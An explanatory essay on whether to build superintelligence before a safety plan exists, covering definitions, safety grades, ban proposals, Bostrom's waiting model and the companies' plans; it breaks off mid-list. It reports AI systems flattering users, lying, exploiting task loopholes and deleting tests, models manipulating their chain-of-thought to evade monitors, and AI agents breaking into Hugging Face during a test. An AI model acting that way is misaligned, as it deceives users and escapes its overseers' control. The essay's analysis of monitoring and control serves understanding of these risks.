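# Building superintelligence before a clear plan exists, and what it would mean for it to be safe

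## Superintelligence, human-level AI and what counts as a plan

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Many leading AI companies have said they want to build one within the next decade, but none has published a complete account of how it would keep one safe. Computer scientists, philosophers and the companies disagree about whether anyone should build one without such an account. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "superintelligence", "human-level" and especially "plan" to mean different things.

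### Superintelligence and human-level AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he applied it to a mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing it until scientists agree that the work is safe and the public accepts it, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The two definitions are nearly equivalent. A single system better than the best chemists at chemistry, the best barristers at law and the best generals at strategy would qualify. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it can only play Go.

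Bostrom no longer writes about superintelligence mainly to warn of its dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and argues that for people now alive, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses an even stricter definition. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. The study limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with modern tools and enough time could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

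Human-level AI here means AI about as capable as top human experts across most cognitive work. A firm could use such a system in place of a senior engineer one day and a tax lawyer the next. Many writers call AI around this level "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they disagree about how capable it must be. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level on essentially all of them, a standard no human being meets. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across the board would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A proposal to "stop at AGI" could therefore mean stopping at very different levels of capability,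 depending on the definition.

Aguirre has a more basic objection to the phrase "human level". People differ enormously in what they can do, so there is no single level to reach. Ability also has many dimensions, so an AI that matches people in some will be far above them in others and below them in the rest. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness.

Could a better yardstick remove the difficulty? The most general one on offer is the Legg–Hutter score, which adds up a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

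score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the system's expected performance on a task and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes that task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a loose guide. The score is continuous, with no point that marks where human level ends and superintelligence begins.

### AI in December 2026

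Current AI systems are strikingly uneven in what they can do. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each produced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science about how long computers must take to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November D. Turturean published an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some jobs are much bigger. In July 2026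 the engineer Jarred Sumner described how AI had moved Bun, a codebase of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

Genewein and colleagues, who list all three results, still place today's models short of AGI because the models, though superhuman in many respects, are not general enough. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. They also estimate that each year computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gives roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain and that nobody knows how much capability another tenfold increase would add.

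### How modern AI is trained

Programmers write the instructions in an ordinary program, but a modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that are set through training. Engineers give the model an example, score its output, and have a computer work out which small changes to the weights would have raised the score. In Aguirre's example, a model learns to label images, and each adjustment makes it give the correct label a slightly higher probability next time. This process repeats a huge number of times. Language models learn in the same way to predict text, drawn from a large fraction of all the good writing in existence. They then go through reinforcement learning, in which the score reflects what human raters or other AI systems prefer, or whether the model succeeded at a task. Training a leading model of early 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on up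 to trillions of weights.

People write the code that trains a model and the code that runs it. Whatever the model has come to aim at is somewhere in its weights, but its makers can't look it up there. This is consistent with Genewein and colleagues' point that the distinctive thing about a digital mind is that we know its full description, because a company can copy a model exactly, pause it or run a thousand copies without being able to say what most of the weights are for.

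Training also does not determine which goal the model has, because it scores outputs, and different goals can produce the same outputs. A model that aims to help people and one that aims for high scores will behave alike as long as helping people earns high scores.

### Alignment, generalisation and recursive self-improvement

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to try to do what its makers, or humanity, intend. If a programmer asks an agent to make a failing software test pass, an aligned agent repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test to get rid of the failure. Alignment concerns what an AI tries to do, so it doesn't guarantee competence, and even a highly competent AI can be misaligned.

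It also matters whose intentions count. Aguirre separates an obedient AI, which does what its user wants, from a "sovereign" one, which follows its own goals and constraints but acts broadly for human wellbeing. In either case he sees three tasks: understanding what the people in question want, building a system that regularly acts on it, and making the system care about it rather than merely act as if it did. He thinks the last is by far the deepest. By caring he means that people have strong enough reason to stake their lives on the system, not that it has feelings.

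Generalisation is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training. For example, a model that learned to be honest in many short conversations with customers may or may not stay honest when it manages a company's accounts overnight with nobody checking its work. Abilities do carry over in ways that surprise people. Aguirre notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learned to generate text accurately and picked up many skills that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. The question is more pressing for superintelligence, because the situations that matter most would be ones that no earlier system had been in.

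Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI. An AI might, for instance, find a cheaper way to train models, and its developers might use the money saved to train a successor that is better at finding such improvements. People worry about this loop because capability could grow faster than exponentially. If capability *x* grows in proportion to itself, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If better AI also raises the growth rate, the equation might instead be d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and starting from *x*₀ the formula reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(*kx*₀).

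This growth could not actually become infinite. Genewein and colleagues point out that the need for experiments, chips and electricity would slow it down, and that in finite systems growth of this kind usually levels off into an S-shaped curve. No one knows when that would happen in AI research.

### Three meanings of "plan"

Whether the companies have a plan for superintelligence depends on what a plan is, and people mean at least three things by it.

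A plan can be a technical method together with an argument that it works, just as a bridge proposal includes a design and calculations showing that the bridge will bear the load. For superintelligence, this would mean a way of training or building the system, plus reasons to believe that it will stay safe when it is more capable than the people testing it. "We will train it to be honest" would not be a plan in this sense, because it gives a method without an argument that the method works.

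A plan can also be a decision procedure that specifies what evidence the developers must collect, what finding triggers a halt, and who has the power to order one. Hospitals follow such rules in drug trials to decide when to stop giving a drug, though the rules don't cover how to make a safe one.

A plan can also be a general direction of research. A prominent example is interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model from its weights and internal activity. This is a sensible direction, but choosing it does not commit anyone to finding an answer by a given date, or to waiting for one.

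Much of the argument comes from confusing different senses of "plan". A company can say it has a plan because it has published rules for testing new models, while a critic says there is no plan because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Both can be right, since the company means a decision procedure and the critic means a technical method. The same confusion arises over a ban, which can be a workable policy without a technical method but needs someone to judge when the conditions for lifting it have been met. The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus.

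### What the companies have published

The broadest outside check on the companies' plans is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts then used it to grade the companies from A to F. Two domains bear directly on plans. "Safety Frameworks" covers companies' published rules for identifying, measuring and handling risks, so it is mostly about decision procedures. "Existential Safety" covers readiness for systems that match or exceed human abilities, including strategy, internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers.

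| Company | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The leading companies do noticeably better on procedures than on readiness, but their procedures still have gaps. The reviewers found that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Several companies have also weakened earlier promises to pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown but did not define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would adjudicate.

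The panel had less to grade on method. It found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the top three, which scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. They earned a D or D+ largely for directions of research, which are plans only in the weakest sense. One reviewer also doubted those directions, and objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention".

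The institute is not neutral. It organised the Statement on Superintelligence, and in February 2026 it launched a campaign for AI regulation. It could spend up to $8 million on the campaign, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). It also chose the panel, and at least one member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the Statement. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Statement, although it counts towards a different domain, Information Sharing.

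A less worried panel might well have given higher marks. The narrower finding, that none of the nine companies has published a complete plan, depends much less on anyone's outlook, since a single published plan could disprove it. But the institute relied mainly on public material, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so it would have trouble telling a company with an excellent secret plan from one with no plan.

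### Four positions

People who accept that no complete plan is public disagree about what to do. Some want nobody to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement that developers can do it safely. Others would make systems somewhat more capable at each step and use what goes wrong with one to make the next one safer. A third group would stop for a time at human-level AI and use it to prepare for anything stronger. A fourth would build only systems whose safety their makers can prove or design in from the start. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls for something close to this, AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", in a statement quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

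## The case for not building superintelligence until its safety is agreed

Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and a failed attempt could kill everyone. Many people conclude that nobody should try until there is good reason to expect success. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in".

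### The signatories and the two conditions

By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The early signatories Hardin lists come from across public life and include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their signatures show that worry about superintelligence is politically respectable, but not that the danger is real. The signatures of Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who are among the most eminent AI researchers, count for more on that question.

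The Statement is narrower than the institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, compares the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He reads the Statement as a request not to build anything that might plausibly be a superintelligence. He argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect the Statement to have almost no effect on ordinary AI development until then.

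To meet the first condition, scientists would have to trust the people building the system as well as the technique, because the wording is "will be done", not "could be done". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues suggest some tests in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alignment researchers would need a record of solving the problems in their field over several years, and would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the system. Opinion is far from such a consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans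 at every task.

Polls can measure public buy-in, but somebody has to decide which public counts and how large a majority is enough. In an American poll that the institute released alongside the Statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, sets a higher standard and wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

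### A single critical attempt

The best-known argument for waiting is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that training strengthens whatever internal drives most easily produce the rewarded behaviour, whether or not the trainers wanted them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare AI developers to natural selection. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, not because they are planning for winter. Beavers have an urge to plug holes when they hear running water. This works as long as leaks make a noise, but beavers ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar has happened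 with chatbots that flatter users, even users at risk of psychosis, because training often rewarded flattery.

Scher and colleagues think a superintelligence with drives like these would pursue something that looks pointless to people, and that human extinction would be a side effect. They add that it might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival AI.

Developers could try to find the bad drives and train them away. But they can only test their methods on systems too weak to take over, because running a stronger system would already risk a takeover. As the discussion in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts it, people can learn from their failures before a certain point, but after it "failure kills the observer". Even if progress is gradual, the methods will at some point have to work on a system more dangerous than any that people have tested.

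It follows that the first system able to take over must already be safe. Yudkowsky made this point in *AGI Ruin* (2022) and again in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where he compares the problem to launching space probes. The Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 330 days before its controllers lost contact, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours into the feed lines, where they exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could have replaced the valve on the ground but couldn't reach it in space.

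Some of this argument is true almost by definition. Testing a system too weak to take over doesn't test one that could, and if everyone is dead nobody can try again. The other premises are empirical. The examples of squirrels and beavers can only suggest what training does to machines. Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. This shows that training fails to produce the intended behavior today, but not how badly it would fail with a superintelligence. The argument also depends on whether a misaligned superintelligence could overpower everyone and whether it would then kill them. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that everyone would die.

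The most contested premise is that tests on weaker systems will not teach developers enough. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, readers quote the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggests that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practise. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied any of this, and that the question is whether people will learn *enough* beforehand. The two sides therefore disagree about how much developers will learn and how much they need to, and the example of the space probes doesn't settle that. Having only one attempt makes failure permanent, but doesn't by itself make it likely. One commenter points out that Germany also had only one attempt at getting past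 the Maginot Line in 1940, and the plan worked.

The case for waiting is stronger when it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance, which they say many experts consider about right, would be unacceptable. They note that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

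### What a prohibition would consist of

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running their existing models and could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

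Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and specialised and come from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit, but only a week to reach the lower one.

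Limits on computation alone would not be enough. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed threefold each year, in ten years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation training run with about a sixty-thousandth of the computation. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

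They would therefore also ban research aimed at more capable general AI, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because people can develop ideas without a data centre.

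The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators. Scher and colleagues say little about what would follow, beyond "other means" of disrupting the work and a comparison with past interventions over arms-control violations.

All this goes well beyond Mowshowitz's reading of the Statement, so a person could easily sign the Statement and reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. They set the limit below existing models because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. The treaty's design may be getting out of date. Scher and colleagues say that if an AI that can do much of AI research already exists, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. AI models are now refuting central assumptions of computer science, so that point may not be far off.

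### Support among governments

Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), he argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. On 23 September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". That summer, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test.

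A *Statement* by Aguirre (2026) includes a summary of what world leaders said at the United Nations that week. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause.

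None of this amounts to a prohibition, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A treaty that the United States is supposed to lead cannot start while its president takes that view. That week, Aguirre demanded licences for AI companies, criminal liability for their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement. Each country could act on these demands alone.

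### Rivals who would not stop

Scher and colleagues accept that if careful developers stop, less careful ones may carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before another country caught up. This is why they want a global ban, but Bostrom warns that one could drive the work into secret programmes.

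Many people worry that an authoritarian state would build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. In *Aligned to whom?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who built a superintelligence would "have" it. They call it "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, agrees. In a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that would strip all states of their sovereignty.

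This reply only works on governments that believe it. A government that trusts its own engineers to control a superintelligence will want to build one, especially if everyone else has stopped. An agreement would therefore need both sides to believe in the danger and to be able to check on each other. The scenario *AI 2040* also relies on a deal between the United States and China. Mowshowitz quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that Xi Jinping personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. That is a small precedent, since neither country had to give up a technological lead.

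Enforcing a ban could itself become oppressive. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, fears that it would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. A supporter of the ban can hold this worry alongside the one behind the suicide button, that nobody would control a superintelligence.

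### Who would decide that it was safe

Ball also complained that any workable version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign". He objected most to a ban "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said "never".

Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate.

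Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of campaigning for a ban before anyone has worked out the details, but it doesn't help much with deciding when to lift one. Legislators who choose the wrong minimum age for work can change it later, whereas a panel that wrongly certified a superintelligence might not get another chance. A careful panel would therefore have strong reasons to keep refusing, and a few dissenters could always claim that the consensus was not yet "broad". A short moratorium could then become a permanent ban, which Bostrom lists among the ways a pause could go wrong.

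### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing could save many of them, so delaying it could mean more deaths. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs those deaths against the risk from superintelligence, counting only the interests of people now alive.

He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

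(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The Statement does not say "never", however, so Bostrom's second model, which allows for waiting, is a fairer test of it. People face a yearly death rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). A person's expected remaining years are then

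E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second counts the years after the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then and the chance that the launch goes well. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If this is negative, it is best not to wait at all.

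Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best wait is then about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. Waiting another year would lower that risk by roughly two percentage points, but the average person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Those deaths cancel the gain, even after allowing for the chance that the launch would have failed anyway.

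Bostrom gives the best waiting time for a range of cases:

| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

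The wait is longest when the risk is high and research is fairly slow, because fast research soon finishes the job and waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress. Other assumptions also change the length of the wait. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once.

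Nobody has measured the initial risk or how quickly research would reduce it, and small changes in either greatly affect how long it is best to wait. At an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is zero if research removes 1% of the risk a year, and more than nine years if it removes 10%.

The model also leaves out future generations, as Bostrom acknowledges. In the model, a 20% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of a fifth of humanity, although only the first could end the human race. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people are counted, very long delays could be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Häggström is furious that Bostrom has now published a calculation that leaves future people out. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and objects that Bostrom never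 mentions consent. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The omissions greatly affect the case for prohibition. At the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, with research removing a tenth of it each year, Bostrom's formula gives no reason to wait. Defending a ban at that level of risk requires caring about future generations or something else the model leaves out, such as consent. At 99%, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the formula favors waiting 35 years even for people who care only about the living, if research removes 1% of the risk a year.

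Waiting would also leave people exposed to the misuse of existing AI and to risks unrelated to AI, some of which a superintelligence might have helped to reduce. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI could also become more capable very suddenly when the ban ended. Scher and colleagues propose restrictions on research that would limit that jump, but they would allow chip production to continue. They concede that this would let a country that broke the treaty build superintelligence faster. If governments scrapped the chips and the chip factories, that country might need a decade or more to build it.

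Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once there is an actual AGI to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe, because they don't think anyone can reliably predict when AI will become that dangerous.

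## The case for working out safety while building, one step at a time

The leading AI companies think people can learn how to make advanced AI safe only by building it. On this view, each generation of systems gives researchers something to study and better tools for making the next one safe, so long as companies build no faster than their confidence in safety allows. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once there is an AGI to study, and the companies say weaker systems have already been speeding it up for years.

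*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, which makes them more dangerous but also far more informative to study.

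### The Superalignment programme

OpenAI made an early public commitment to this approach in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

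Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, run it on a huge amount of computing power, and have it help align stronger systems. They needed a training method that would work on tasks too hard for people to judge, and ways to check that the resulting model was aligned. They also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their checks could detect the misalignment.

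OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power. The team didn't get far enough to find out whether AI can help to align AI. But its history suggests that a company with products to ship may not protect a long safety project, even one it has announced publicly.

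### OpenAI's course in 2026

The idea continued after the team ended, and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes its current version. Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and in June 2026 he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out three priorities for the company. One is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. The others are to deliver the scientific and economic benefits of AI and to give everyone a personal AGI. Pachocki calls the work on automated research and alignment by far the most urgent.

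His best evidence for learning by building is that safety methods have so far come out of the work of building AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method that trains a model on people's ratings, was also key to training early AI assistants. Another example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad intentions. Nobody could have tried this before companies built models that reason in words.

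The method depends on not training the model to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI scores the result of the reasoning but tries not to score the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad idea there. If trainers punished every suspicious thought, the model might learn to make its reasoning look harmless while doing the same things. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first such model, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to tidy it up.

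Progress in AI gave OpenAI this kind of monitoring, which is its main way of checking on its models. Unfortunately, Pachocki says, further progress is making it less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes to restore some of the lost reliability, partly with monitors that have access to a model's internal activity.

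OpenAI trains its models to behave well in two main ways, and Pachocki openly acknowledges the weaknesses of both. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI judging the model's actions against a written specification. This works well on average but depends heavily on which situations the training covered. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face refrained from manipulating people but still broke into computers.

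The other way is to build on what a model has learned from its training texts, for instance by adding texts that encourage good conduct. But if developers later train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves those goals.

OpenAI's models seem to be improving. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

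Pachocki proposes building up safety cases as systems become more capable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. For AI, each new case would draw on what researchers had learned from earlier systems, and a company that couldn't make a convincing one would hold back. He also wants the companies' voluntary safety rules to become compulsory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce.

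By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). The company says it now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's four years would have run out, it wants an automated AI researcher that can set its own questions. This goal is broader than that of the Superalignment team, which wanted an automated researcher for alignment specifically. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems.

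Pachocki says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against the dangers of other AI. Kahn finds this circular, since it makes more powerful AI the answer to powerful AI. The approach could still make sense, just as laboratories grow dangerous viruses to make vaccines, but that depends on whether automated research helps safety as much as it helps capability. Some evidence is encouraging. For example, *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports that Anthropic's models did much better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. But Pachocki says current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. It is much harder to measure whether a model will stay honest when nobody is watching than whether it can write working code.

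### Google DeepMind's assumption of gradual progress

Lessons from one system help with the next only if the two are similar enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. If this holds, developers could test their safety measures on slightly weaker systems and discover mistaken assumptions before they did great harm.

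The approach has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, with AI helping people judge answers they could not judge alone. In case this training fails, they also use monitoring and limits on access to stop a misaligned model from doing serious damage.

Continuity here means that capability rises smoothly with the resources that go into it, however fast either grows. If AI agents multiply the research effort, capability could rise smoothly but still too fast for the people testing it to keep up. Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from chatbots to an AI that could replace all human labour would very probably bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as those of the past three years, though he does not predict a leap like that. He also describes OpenAI's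 largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

### Anthropic's proposals for pacing

By September 2026 Amodei had decided, for two reasons, that building carefully was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm of more capable agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

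His September plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever other companies did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need help from governments, because competitors cannot legally make every kind of agreement.
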